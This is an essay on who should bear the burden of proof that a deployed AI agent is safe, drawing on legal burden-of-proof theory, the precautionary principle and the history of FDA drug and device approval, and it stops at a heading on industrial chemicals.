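# Who should bear the burden of proof that a deployed AI agent is safe

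## What a burden of proof decides

A burden of proof is a rule about which side of a dispute has to supply evidence, and which side loses if no convincing evidence turns up. Courts use such rules in lawsuits and criminal trials, and regulators use them when deciding whether a firm may sell a drug or open a power plant before anyone knows for certain how it will turn out. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software or machines with limited human direction. Somebody has to decide whether to let these agents run, even though for many of them nobody can show whether they are safe or dangerous.

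Suppose a company wants an agent to handle its purchasing by reading invoices, picking suppliers and paying them from the company's accounts. The developer (the organisation that built and trained the agent) has published no safety tests. The deployer (the organisation that puts it to use, here the company) has watched one demonstration, which went fine. As far as anyone knows, the agent has never paid a forged invoice, but nobody has tried to make it pay one either.

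An enthusiast will say the company should switch the agent on because nobody has found anything wrong, while a sceptic will say it should wait because nobody has checked. They agree on the known facts but disagree about who should have to find the missing ones.

### Production, persuasion, standard and default

"Burden of proof" can mean two things, which lawyers separate. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward evidence on a question. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the question undecided. The two burdens can fall on opposing sides. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) gives the example of self-defence in a criminal trial. The defendant has to offer some evidence of self-defence, but the prosecution then has to convince the court that the defendant did not act in self-defence. If the court is still in doubt, the prosecution fails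 on that point.

The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which is how convincing the evidence must be for a party to meet its burden. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A default rule determines what happens when neither side offers enough evidence. Under such a rule, the purchasing agent might run, stay off, or run with a cap on every payment.

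Legislators have to decide separately who bears the burden of proof and how sure the court must be. Hay and Spier (1997) explain why in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*. Suppose a videotape shows whether the defendant in an accident lawsuit was careless. Both sides have the tape and know what is on it, but the court does not. Everyone expects the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody plays the tape, and nobody does. The court can then conclude that the defendant was careless, because a careful defendant would have played it. This reasoning works whether the court needs to be 1% sure or 99% sure, so the standard of proof doesn't determine who has to produce the evidence.

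Any of four parties could bear the burden of proof for the purchasing agent. The developer might have to publish tests before selling the agent. The deployer might have to try it on a copy of its accounts before handing over the real ones. A regulator might have to show that the agent is dangerous before ordering anyone to turn it off. And if the agent sends a supplier's money to a thief, the supplier might have to prove in court that a flaw in the agent caused the loss. Laws can also split the burden, as in the self-defence case. A regulator might only need to point to a plausible danger, and the developer would then have to persuade it that the agent is safe.

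A reverse onus requires the maker or user of a thing to show that it is safe, when others would normally have to show that it is dangerous. A related device is the rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law draws until the other side disproves it. Courts presume that a letter reached its addressee, and that a person inexplicably missing for seven years is dead. Hay and Spier explain that courts presume these things because they are almost always true. Other presumptions depend on who holds the evidence. If goods come back damaged from a person looking after them, courts presume that person was negligent, because he or she can best find out what happened.

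### How sure is sure enough

Some arithmetic helps with the standard. Call the benefit of running the agent B if it is safe, and the loss L if it is not. Let p be the probability that it is unsafe. Running it is worth (1 − p) × B − p × L on average, and leaving it off is worth zero. Running it therefore pays only when

p < B / (B + L).

Suppose the agent would save the company $100,000 if it works properly and cost it $1.9 million if it doesn't, say because fraudsters learn to talk it into paying them. In units of $100,000, B is 1 and L is 19, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Suppose also that one in ten agents of this kind is unsafe. Without tests to distinguish this agent from the rest, p stays at 10% and the company should leave it off, even though the agent is nine times as likely to be safe as unsafe.

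Now the developer runs a test that safe agents pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 agents, the 900 safe ones produce 855 passes and the 100 unsafe ones produce 60, so an agent that passes has a 60/915, or 6.6%, chance of being unsafe. That is lower than the 10% chance before the test, but still too high to meet the burden. If unsafe agents pass only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 30/885, or 3.4%, which is low enough that the agent may run.

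| What the company has seen | Probability that the agent is unsafe | Average value of running it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | −1.00 | Leave off |
| A pass, on a test that 60% of unsafe agents pass | 6.6% | −0.31 | Leave off |
| A pass, on a test that 30% of unsafe agents pass | 3.4% | +0.32 | Run |

The break-even point is a test that 45% of unsafe agents pass. So a company that reports only that its agent passed a safety test has shown little. It also needs to know how often an unsafe agent would pass, which is much harder to measure because someone has to build or find unsafe agents to test.

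Safety quickly becomes harder to prove as the stakes rise. With a loss of 99 instead of 19, the threshold falls to 1%. Even two independent passes on the stricter test leave a probability of 1.1%, just above the threshold. At some point a duty to prove safety becomes a ban, because no test that anyone knows how to run could satisfy it.

The formula accounts for two kinds of mistake, a false approval that lets an unsafe product through and a false refusal that keeps a safe one out. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) criticizes lawyers for spending remarkably little effort on how to trade these off. The usual civil standard ignores the stakes. Under that standard, the purchasing agent would be allowed to run, at an expected loss, because it is more likely safe than unsafe. The standard is right only if B and L happen to be equal. Kaplow points out that no sensible doctor would decide on surgery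 by asking only whether the chance of disease is above 50%, without considering how the operation would help a sick patient or harm a healthy one.

For licences and other permissions that come before the act, Kaplow finds the best threshold by asking what happens if the authority becomes slightly stricter. It blocks a few more harmful acts and a few more harmless ones. How many of each depends on how many people apply to do each kind of act and how often each kind produces evidence right at the borderline. When these numbers are multiplied by what is at stake per act, the best threshold is where the gain from blocking the extra harmful acts equals the benefit lost by blocking the extra harmless ones. Rearranged into odds, that balance gives B / (B + L), provided that any private benefit from the harmful act has already been subtracted from L.

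Liability after the fact needs a different calculation, because people adjust their behaviour to it in advance. If injured suppliers can win easily, developers will be more reluctant to sell dangerous agents, which Kaplow counts as deterrence. They will also be more reluctant to sell harmless ones, for fear of losing a case they ought to win. Kaplow calls this chilling and gives the example of doctors who avoid high-risk patients. The right amount of proof for a lawsuit against the developer could therefore be quite different from the right amount for allowing the agent to run. Many rules both punish past conduct and prevent future harm. Revoking a licence, for instance, punishes what someone did and stops them from doing it again.

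The weakest part of this example is the 10% starting estimate. Kaplow acknowledges that the starting estimate matters a great deal in a licensing decision, and lawyers disagree about whether courts should use such estimates at all. For a new kind of agent, there is no record of a thousand predecessors to base the estimate on. If the developer can get everyone to accept 2% as the starting point, the agent meets the 5% threshold without any tests. Much of the disagreement over who bears the burden is probably about the starting estimate.

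### What silence proves

Refusing an untested agent can look like an argument from ignorance, the fallacy of treating a lack of proof against a claim as proof for it. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses the scholar Gaskins, who saw this fallacy behind more and more public debate, in the form "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Gaskins thought that skilled lawyers use burdens of proof to direct such arguments against each other.

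Both sides of the agent debate can commit the fallacy, either by arguing that an agent is safe because nobody has shown that it is dangerous, or by arguing that it is dangerous because nobody has shown that it is safe. The company that leaves its agent off doesn't need either argument. It is still 90% confident that the agent is safe, but that isn't enough for it to risk 19 to win 1. A default rule is for deciding what to do when people don't know whether an agent is safe, so they can follow it and still admit that they don't know.

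A lack of evidence that an agent is dangerous is informative if someone has searched in a way that would probably have found such evidence. A search that would expose 70% of unsafe agents, and finds nothing, is decent evidence of safety, and is equivalent to the stricter test in the table. A search that would expose only 40% is weaker evidence. Not searching at all is like using a test that every agent passes, so it leaves the 10% unchanged. This is why "no known incidents" is such weak evidence from a developer who has never looked for problems and may prefer not to.

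Silence is more informative when it comes from someone who ought to know. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, models an arbitrator who must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. Both parties can submit material that the arbitrator can check. But the arbitrator cannot check how much they know, so a party that submits nothing might be withholding bad news or might have nothing to submit. This defeats the simple prediction known as unravelling, in which everyone with good results discloses them and silence can only mean bad ones. Shin finds that the arbitrator can still follow a fairly simple rule, based on probabilities for the possible facts of the case that depend on how precise each side's information is likely to be.

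When neither side produces proof, the probability that an agent is unsafe depends on which side was more likely to have it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are unsafe. If the developer of a safe agent would have proof of its safety 90% of the time, and an outside critic would have proof against an unsafe agent only 20% of the time, there would be no proof either way for 90 safe agents and 80 unsafe ones. The probability that one of these agents is unsafe is 47%, up from 10% for all agents. If the two figures are swapped, so that the critic is the one who usually knows, 720 safe agents and 10 unsafe ones are left without proof. The probability drops to 1.4%, and the company can go ahead.

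The same lack of evidence thus supports opposite decisions, depending on which party was likely to have evidence. This is the argument for putting the burden on the better-informed party, who will usually be the developer of the AI agent. The argument is weaker against a three-person start-up that plausibly never had the money to test, although the company would still be at 10%, above the 5% threshold.

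### Who should have to produce the evidence

Hay and Spier allocate the burden of proof to minimise spending on evidence. In their model, the side with the burden presents evidence only when it is favourable, and the other side never presents any. A plaintiff with the burden therefore spends money on evidence only when the defendant did wrong, and a defendant with the burden does so only when innocent. The court should give the burden to the plaintiff if the probability of wrongdoing times the plaintiff's cost of showing it is less than the probability of innocence times the defendant's cost of showing innocence, and to the defendant if it is greater.

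The burden of proof should depend on how likely wrongdoing is as well as on which party can get the evidence more cheaply, though people often mention only the second. When most defendants behave well, a rule that makes defendants prove it requires many innocent people to produce evidence. In one of Hay and Spier's illustrations, 90% of defendants behave well and the plaintiff's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's. The plaintiff should still carry the burden in that case unless the facts known at the start are at least six times more likely under wrongdoing than under good behaviour. A surgical instrument left inside a patient would meet that threshold, but a failed operation alone would not.

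By the same comparison, if one purchasing agent in ten is unsafe, the developer should have to prove safety only if proving danger would cost an outsider more than nine times what proving safety would cost the developer. The difference may be that large, because an outsider has no access to the training data or the model's internals, and perhaps only limited access to the agent itself. Courts can order a party to hand over its files, but Hay and Spier count that as a cost too, since an outsider who doesn't know which files matter has to search them all. They use the same logic to explain why American taxpayers bear the burden of proof in disputes with the tax authority over unpaid income tax, because the taxpayer knows where the records are. The deployer knows little about how the developer trained the agent, but it knows better than anyone which accounts the agent can reach and who approves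 its payments, so it makes sense to ask the deployer about those.

The model's assumptions about evidence fit an untested agent badly. Hay and Spier assume that the evidence exists, that both sides know what it shows, and that the court sees either all of it or none. In the purchasing case, nobody has the evidence because nobody has run the tests. The relevant cost is therefore that of creating evidence, and the main effect a burden of proof can have is to get somebody to create it. Once the developer runs the tests, it could show the regulator the good results and withhold the others.

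It is less clear whether the burden also makes developers more careful. Under Hay and Spier's assumptions, it makes no difference. Careless defendants lose and careful ones win whichever side has to present evidence first, so the incentive to take care is the same either way, as long as the law requires a sensible level of care. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, concludes that when a dispute is about how one party behaved, the burden affects that behaviour most if it falls on the other party. Taken at face value, this favours making regulators and injured people prove that a developer was careless. It is a good reason to doubt that putting the burden on developers is the best way to encourage care, but a weaker reason to doubt it as a way to get tests done, since a defrauded supplier can hardly run experiments on someone else's agent.

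Instead of assigning a burden of proof, a regulator could test the agent itself. Economists have tended to be unenthusiastic about the equivalent in court, where the judge investigates. Hay and Spier note that such a judge has to gather evidence in every case, whereas a party who already knows the answer gathers it only when it helps their side. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds that hearing two opposing parties works better than investigating, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can then place the burden of proof where it draws out the most information. Both arguments assume that the parties already know something. If nobody has tested an agent, a regulator with a good laboratory might do no worse than the developer.

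### Precaution, and the risks of refusing

Environmental lawyers and activists were arguing over the burden of proof long before anyone deployed an AI agent. They use the term "precautionary principle" for a family of rules about acting on possible harms before science has settled them. The mild versions say only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, which leaves open who has to prove what. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, for instance, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

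The best-known strong version of the precautionary principle is a statement agreed by 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, gives the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under the statement, when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. The statement doesn't specify how much proof is enough. In their summary, the organisers went further and said that those responsible must vouch that an activity is harmless. A developer could accept the statement but couldn't meet the summary's requirement, since no one can vouch that an agent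 with access to a bank account is harmless.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects to the strong version of the principle but not to the mild ones. He takes the strong version to require regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. He argues that every option carries risks. Banning a product may push people towards a more dangerous one, and doing nothing also harms people. A principle that forbids creating risks therefore forbids every option, including inaction, and Sunstein calls it "literally paralyzing". He argues that people think it gives guidance because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses from something new more sharply than the benefits they forgo without it, and they overlook knock-on effects.

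Sunstein is right that refusal isn't free. The formula above valued leaving the agent off at zero, but the clerks who do the purchasing now also pay forged invoices. Suppose that keeping them costs the company 0.5 in fraud that the agent would prevent, whether or not it is safe in other ways. That adds 0.5 to the benefit of running the agent and takes 0.5 off the loss, so the threshold rises from 1/20 to 1.5/20, or 7.5%. Passing the weaker test is now enough. If the fraud costs 2 instead, the threshold is 15%, and the company should run the agent with no tests at all. Sunstein's point can therefore reverse the default, but somebody still has to produce evidence of how much refusal costs.

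Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, makes much the same reply in legal terms. Sachs says that Sunstein attacked a caricature of the principle. Sachs defines it as a presumption that activities posing serious threats will be regulated, which the proponent of an activity has to overcome. Legislators choose how much the proponent must show. If they chose a cost-benefit test, the proponent would have to do the analysis and persuade the regulator that the benefits outweigh the harms. Sunstein partly concedes this when he remarks that, under the Wingspread wording, everything depends on what those with the burden have to show. The two disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, although Sachs also wants room for values that cost-benefit analysis handles badly, such as fairness to future generations.

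The remaining worry is how permit schemes work in practice. Sachs admits that they can be slow and open to political favouritism, and that an underfunded reviewer provides little more than the appearance of scrutiny. He doesn't want the strong principle applied to every risk. He also notes that the default can be a warning, a partial prohibition or a limit on where the activity takes place, rather than a ban. For the purchasing agent, the company could cap each payment and have a clerk approve anything large. The agent would be less useful, so B might fall to 0.5, but the damage it could do might fall to 3. The threshold would then be 0.5/3.5, or about 14%, and the untested agent could start work on those terms while the developer ran the tests that might justify lifting the cap.

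## Medicines and medical devices: no sale until the maker proves its case

American drug law is probably the best-documented reverse onus. A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until it has persuaded the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and works. Congress required companies to show safety in 1938 and effectiveness in 1962. The 1962 law also made them wait for the FDA's approval, whereas before they could start selling a drug if the agency didn't respond in time.

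### Two laws, two defaults

In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, one of the first antibacterial drugs, that was meant to appeal to children. According to the FDA, the solvent was a highly toxic relative of antifreeze, and nobody had tested the product. It killed 105 patients, by the count in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), and the company had no legal duty to check for toxicity beforehand. Most people already thought the 1906 law was obsolete, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, but Congress had stalled on a replacement until the deaths prompted it to act.

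Under the 1938 act, a company had to file an application with evidence of safety. If the agency did nothing, the application took effect on the sixtieth day and the company could start selling. The agency could postpone that date to day 180 at the latest, or refuse the application after a hearing.

The agency avoided this by declaring applications incomplete. In 1954 Marko Durovic applied to sell Krebiozen, a supposed cancer treatment. Forty days later the agency replied that the application was incomplete and so could not be filed. A second application, in 1961, got the same answer. Durovic's side later argued that both had taken effect because the time limit had passed. In *Durovic v. Richardson* (1973), a federal appeals court disagreed, because an incomplete application doesn't count as filed and so the time limit had never begun to run. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank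 critical of the agency, likewise complained that officials stretched the 180 days by asking for more information. Approving applications by default when an agency doesn't respond in time invites disputes over when the time limit starts.

After thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Canada, Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which prohibit anyone from selling a new drug without an approval. The agency has 180 days to approve the drug or offer the applicant a hearing, but missing that deadline no longer lets the drug onto the market. Companies must also provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The law defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its maker claims.

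The new default determines what happens to drugs the agency hasn't reviewed, while the new evidence requirement affects only the drugs it reviews. Suppose 100 applications arrive, ten of them for unsafe drugs, and the agency has time to review only 60. If the other 40 are typical, they include four unsafe drugs and 36 safe ones. All 40 would go on sale under the 1938 default, and none would under the 1962 default. Raising the standard of proof would change only the decisions on the 60 drugs under review. The standard for safety barely changed in 1962, since officials could already refuse a drug when its tests failed to show that it was safe.

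The new default also means that a slow review costs the company sales, so the company has a reason to submit a complete file and to want a well-staffed agency. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and the agency has promised in return to decide most applications by set deadlines. These deadlines may have brought back some of the old pressure. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data.

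A drug maker loses if it doesn't supply the evidence. Officials must refuse a drug if they have "insufficient information" to tell whether it is safe, and they can withdraw an approval if the maker repeatedly fails to keep records or won't let inspectors see them. The FDA also had to review the effectiveness of drugs it had allowed onto the market based on safety alone. One maker of citrus-based drugs submitted no adequate studies during this review and lost its approvals, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in a 1973 case, without anyone having to prove that the drugs were ineffective.

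### A test that bad applicants won't pay for

Approval rules also affect which drugs companies submit. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, treats an application as a bet by a company that knows more about its drug than the regulator does. The company pays c for a clinical trial. If the drug is useless, it passes by luck with probability α, the false-approval rate, and the company then earns b. Applying with a useless drug loses money on average whenever

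α < c / b.

If the trial costs $50 million and approval earns $1 billion, a maker testing an ineffective product loses money on average when the false-approval rate is below 5%. Repeating the trial doesn't help as long as each attempt costs another $50 million.

Section one's arithmetic treated the share of unsafe products as fixed, but here that share depends on the test. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a $10 million trial passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, the owner of a useless drug would lose $5 million on average and so doesn't run the trial, which means every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the owner would make $40 million on average. With the same test and 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless.

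Bates and colleagues also worked out what a known placebo would earn under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming $50 million in trial costs:

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Average gain if approval earns $1 billion | If it earns $10 billion | If it earns $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials out of two | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
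| Success in one trial at a stricter cut-off | 0.5% | −$45 million | 0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though not unprecedented. The agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed.

Tetenov's rule ignores how badly a useless drug would hurt patients, because if no maker of a bad drug applies, there is no harm to weigh. This makes the rule attractive to a regulator that doesn't know how many bad drugs exist. Such a regulator can hardly find out, because makers who are deterred from applying never appear in any data. A regulator with a decent estimate would set a somewhat looser test, letting in a few slightly harmful products so that more good ones pass.

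Tetenov's 2017 lecture *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* estimates how low a useless drug's chance of approval must be to deter a company from testing it. Using averages from a survey of drug companies, the lecture divides the $119.2 million cost of a trial by the $802 million earned from an approved drug, which gives 14.9%. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the figure is 2.7%. People who directly weigh the harm to patients from approving useless drugs against the harm from rejecting good ones can arrive at higher rates. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, reports a calculation that puts the ideal rate at 27.9% for some deadly diseases, because desperate patients lose little by trying a drug that doesn't work. But at Tetenov's averages, a useless drug with a 27.9% chance of approval would bring in an expected $224 million or so for a $119 million trial. Companies would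 have good reason to submit more useless drugs, and the calculation would no longer fit the drugs being submitted.

A reviewer in The Cancer Letter objects that a company gambling on a useless drug must first get it through earlier trials. Of 400 such drugs, 360 fail in mid-stage trials at a cost of $1.8 billion, and the other 40 need final trials costing $880 million to produce one approval. The payoff from that approval would have to exceed $2.5 billion. This is a fair objection to the sums, and it also shows that the deterrent is the whole sequence of required trials. Most companies also don't know that their drug is useless. Tetenov extends the result to companies that are unsure, under some further assumptions. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, report support from public drug-approval data for a related model in which applicants have only private beliefs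 about their product.

### Who decides when there is enough research

Deterrence is about whether a company starts a trial, and *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models when it stops. In the model, a company pays for research continuously, and the results are public. Each result raises or lowers everyone's estimate of the probability that the drug is good. The company earns the same from approval whether the drug is good or bad, but the approver gains from a good drug and loses from a bad one. Research ends when the estimate is high enough for approval, or when it is so low that the company gives up because more research would cost more than its remaining chance of approval is worth.

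Suppose the approver breaks even when it is 95% confident in the drug, as in the purchasing example. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements, which they match loosely to American history:

- Before 1938 the company chose when to stop and made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to doctors and patients. It stops as soon as confidence reaches 95%, since more research could only hurt it.
- Under the 1938 act the agency could keep asking for more. It doesn't pay for the research, so it holds out for a higher figure, say 99%. Companies see this coming and abandon more drugs early.
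- After 1962 the agency could announce a standard in advance. The model predicts a standard somewhere in between, say 97%, because a promise not to ask for too much keeps companies working on drugs they would otherwise drop.

Announcing a standard in advance is better for both sides than leaving it open. Whether the company should have the authority is less clear. If research were free and nobody minded waiting, an agency that commits to a standard would make no mistakes, while companies with authority would get too many bad drugs approved. But if research is expensive enough, or people mind waiting enough, giving the company authority does better overall. This is because the agency ignores both the cost of the trials and the company's gain from approval, so it demands too much and companies give up on too many good drugs. In the model, a high enough price for the drug has the same effect.

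This is a weaker case for laissez-faire than it sounds. The applicant with authority still has to bring the other side to 95%, using results that everyone can see. Henry and Ottaviani assume truthful reporting, and they count a dollar of company profit the same as a dollar of benefit to patients. They also assume that the person deciding imposes no losses on anyone else, but a supplier who loses money to somebody else's purchasing agent never got a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

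In the model, an agency that cares about the cost of trials as well as the patients should also block research altogether when a drug looks unpromising from the start. It does this by setting a standard so high that the company doesn't try to meet it. Henry and Ottaviani compare this with the FDA's power to stop human trials before they begin. In 2013 the FDA put 8.9% of 1,410 applications for such trials on hold, and later let about half of those go ahead.

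### Adding withdrawal and lawsuits

Besides requiring approval before sale, a regulator can order a product off the market, and injured people can sue. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, look for the best combination of these tools when people keep learning about a product after its launch. The answer depends on how much of the product's benefit goes to people other than its maker. If others get little of it, the company is too willing to take risks, because it collects nearly all the gains from a good product and escapes the losses from a bad one. The regulator should then set approval and withdrawal standards at their ideal levels and use liability to make the company more cautious. If the public gets most of the benefit, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, the company does too little research, so the regulator should relax both standards and remove liability.

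By that reasoning, drug makers have a decent claim to protection from lawsuits, but the Supreme Court denied them that protection in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Court had protected the makers of approved medical devices.

None of this guarantees that a company will voluntarily look for harm. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) study a company that can spend part of its budget investigating its product's dangers, but doing so lowers its chance of finishing the product. The regulator can act only after launch. It can fine the company if someone has established the harm, and it may be able to ban the product if nobody has.

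Suppose a product would earn its maker 100. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown and fines companies that report a danger, the company keeps the full 100 by staying ignorant, so it doesn't investigate. If the regulator bans such products but also fines away the full 100 when a danger is known, the company gets nothing either way and again doesn't investigate. If the ban stays but the fine is only 60, the company earns 40 by finding and reporting the danger. Treating missing evidence as a sign of danger therefore leads companies to investigate only if they can keep some of their profit after reporting bad news. Figueroa and colleagues find that encouraging investigation this way leads the regulator to worse decisions after launch, because the best decisions would require different fines and bans. Their model also assumes that the maker can't easily modify the product, which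 fits drugs better than software, because developers can often fix a flaw once they find it.

### What the burden did to innovation

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of the 1962 law is Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman used pre-1962 data to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. The model predicted little change, but introductions fell from more than 40 new chemical entities a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman estimated that consumers lost as much, on balance, as they would from a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs.

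This comparison is weak because it covers one country before and after one date, and thalidomide alone would have made companies and doctors more cautious. New drug introductions had also started to fall before the law passed. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with the United Kingdom, which had responded to thalidomide with a much lighter review. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States and threefold in the United Kingdom. So the American law probably reduced innovation, but a large part of the decline would have happened anyway.

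Peltzman also judged from what doctors kept prescribing that few of the older drugs were ineffective. But by 1984, the FDA's review of those drugs had found 1,051 of 3,443 products, about three in ten, to be ineffective. Measuring innovation by the number of new drugs counts the loss of a useless drug as a loss of innovation.

Medical devices offer better comparisons, because the FDA sorts them by risk. The riskiest need full approval, with clinical evidence. Most medium-risk devices need only clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Many low-risk devices need neither. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first high-risk device of each kind with the ones that followed it. The pioneers waited 7.2 months, or 34%, longer for approval, and small firms were less likely to be pioneers. Technical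 novelty explained little of the gap, and waits shortened once the FDA published guidelines on the evidence it wanted. Much of the burden on pioneers therefore came from the FDA not having settled what counts as proof.

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of device that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated category with similar types that it did not move. The quantity and quality of innovation rose after the move, especially among small and inexperienced firms. More firms entered, and procedures using the devices became cheaper. Deaths and serious injuries from defective devices did not measurably increase, and for some types the rate of reported harm fell.

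Rogers attributes this to liability. *Riegel* protects makers of fully approved devices but mostly doesn't protect makers of devices in the lighter categories, so the move exposed makers to lawsuits and gave them a reason to design more safely. The study is the strongest evidence in the medical literature against keeping the burden on the maker before sale. But the FDA chose which devices to move, and it had years of experience with them. The study is therefore a good argument for lifting the burden once a product type has a record, but a much weaker one for lifting it before then.

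### What companies kept back

Drug companies gave the regulator evidence, but for a long time they could choose how much of it anyone else saw. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) traced 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files to the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that suggested success, and only three were published in a way that agreed with the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% were positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The published results made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did.

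This is selective disclosure, and the simple unravelling prediction fails for the reason Shin gave. Doctors couldn't treat a missing trial as bad news because they didn't know it existed. The FDA did know, but it could still approve an antidepressant on two positive trials even if others had failed, so running more trials could help a useless drug get approved. The probability that such a drug gets at least two positive results by chance rises from about 0.06% with two trials to about 0.6% with five.

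The remedy was to make companies announce trials before the results came in. Leading medical journals began to insist on this in 2005. In 2007 Congress required companies to register most trials of approved products in a public database and to post the results there, normally within a year of the trial's end. Compliance has been patchy. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that of 4,209 trials due to report results, 41% had done so on time and 64% at all.

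Reporting has nevertheless improved. Turner and colleagues repeated their study in 2022 with four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials, compared with about a tenth of the negative trials of the older drugs, and had exaggerated the drugs' effects about half as much. The newer drugs differ from the older ones in other ways, so the registration rules may not explain all of the improvement.

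### An FDA for AI agents

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a federal agency that would keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had shown in trials that they were safe and effective, an idea that has since appeared in bills on AI models. The history of drug regulation supports the central claim. The sulfanilamide company had no reason to test its drug before 1938, but after 1962 no company could sell a new drug without testing it. A developer who can earn money from an untested purchasing agent is in much the same position as the sulfanilamide company.

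Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum of experiments plus a licence that depends on them. They think the most capable AI models fit this definition badly in several ways. The product is hard to define. Nobody can put sensible probabilities on some of the harms, and harms may spread well beyond the user. Responsibility is split between developers, deployers and others. They don't rule out approval, and they expect better testing methods to remove some of these difficulties.

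The purchasing agent is harder to define as a product than a pill because it can change after approval. Within three months, the developer may have updated its model and the deployer may have connected it to another bank account. Reapproving every change would be impractical. The FDA faces a version of this problem with the more than a thousand medical devices using AI that it has authorised. Since 2022 it has had explicit legal power to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the maker can update it within agreed limits without seeking approval again. The same could work for an agent whose developer can say in advance what will change, but it wouldn't cover a deployer who adds a bank account.

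The lack of agreed endpoints is a bigger gap. Regulators and companies mostly agree that a heart drug should prevent heart attacks, and they agree on how to count them. There is no comparable measure of an agent's general safety, though there could be one for a narrow job, such as money paid to the wrong people per thousand invoices. Stern's result suggests that even rough measures are worth publishing early, because the confusion would otherwise hurt developers of new kinds of agent.

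Randomised trials suit AI agents better than critics sometimes suggest. The company could assign invoices at random to the agent or to a clerk and compare the losses. If the agent handled 3,000 invoices without one wrong payment, the company could be 95% confident that the agent's error rate on similar invoices was below one in 1,000. But a trial that measures everyday errors can still reveal little about deliberate attacks, because a thief who learns how the agent works will change tactics. Drug trials don't have this problem, since a disease can't deliberately adapt to the drug.

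Tetenov's deterrent may transfer worst of all, because software tests are cheap to repeat. Suppose a set of tests costs $200,000 to build and approval is worth $20 million. A false-approval rate just under 1% should then deter developers from submitting unsafe agents. But if each further run costs only $2,000, the developer of an unsafe agent can run the tests 100 times for $398,000. If the runs' results are independent, it has about a 63% chance of at least one pass to show the regulator. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026) shows more generally that a regulator should correct for the number of hypotheses tested to the extent that research costs don't rise with it. In drug trials each new attempt costs millions, which limits the problem. For agents, the regulator would need to know how many runs there were, so developers would have to register each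 run before starting it, as drug companies now register trials. Somebody would also need access to the developer's computing logs to check that every run was registered.

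## Industrial chemicals: opposite defaults and the choice not to test

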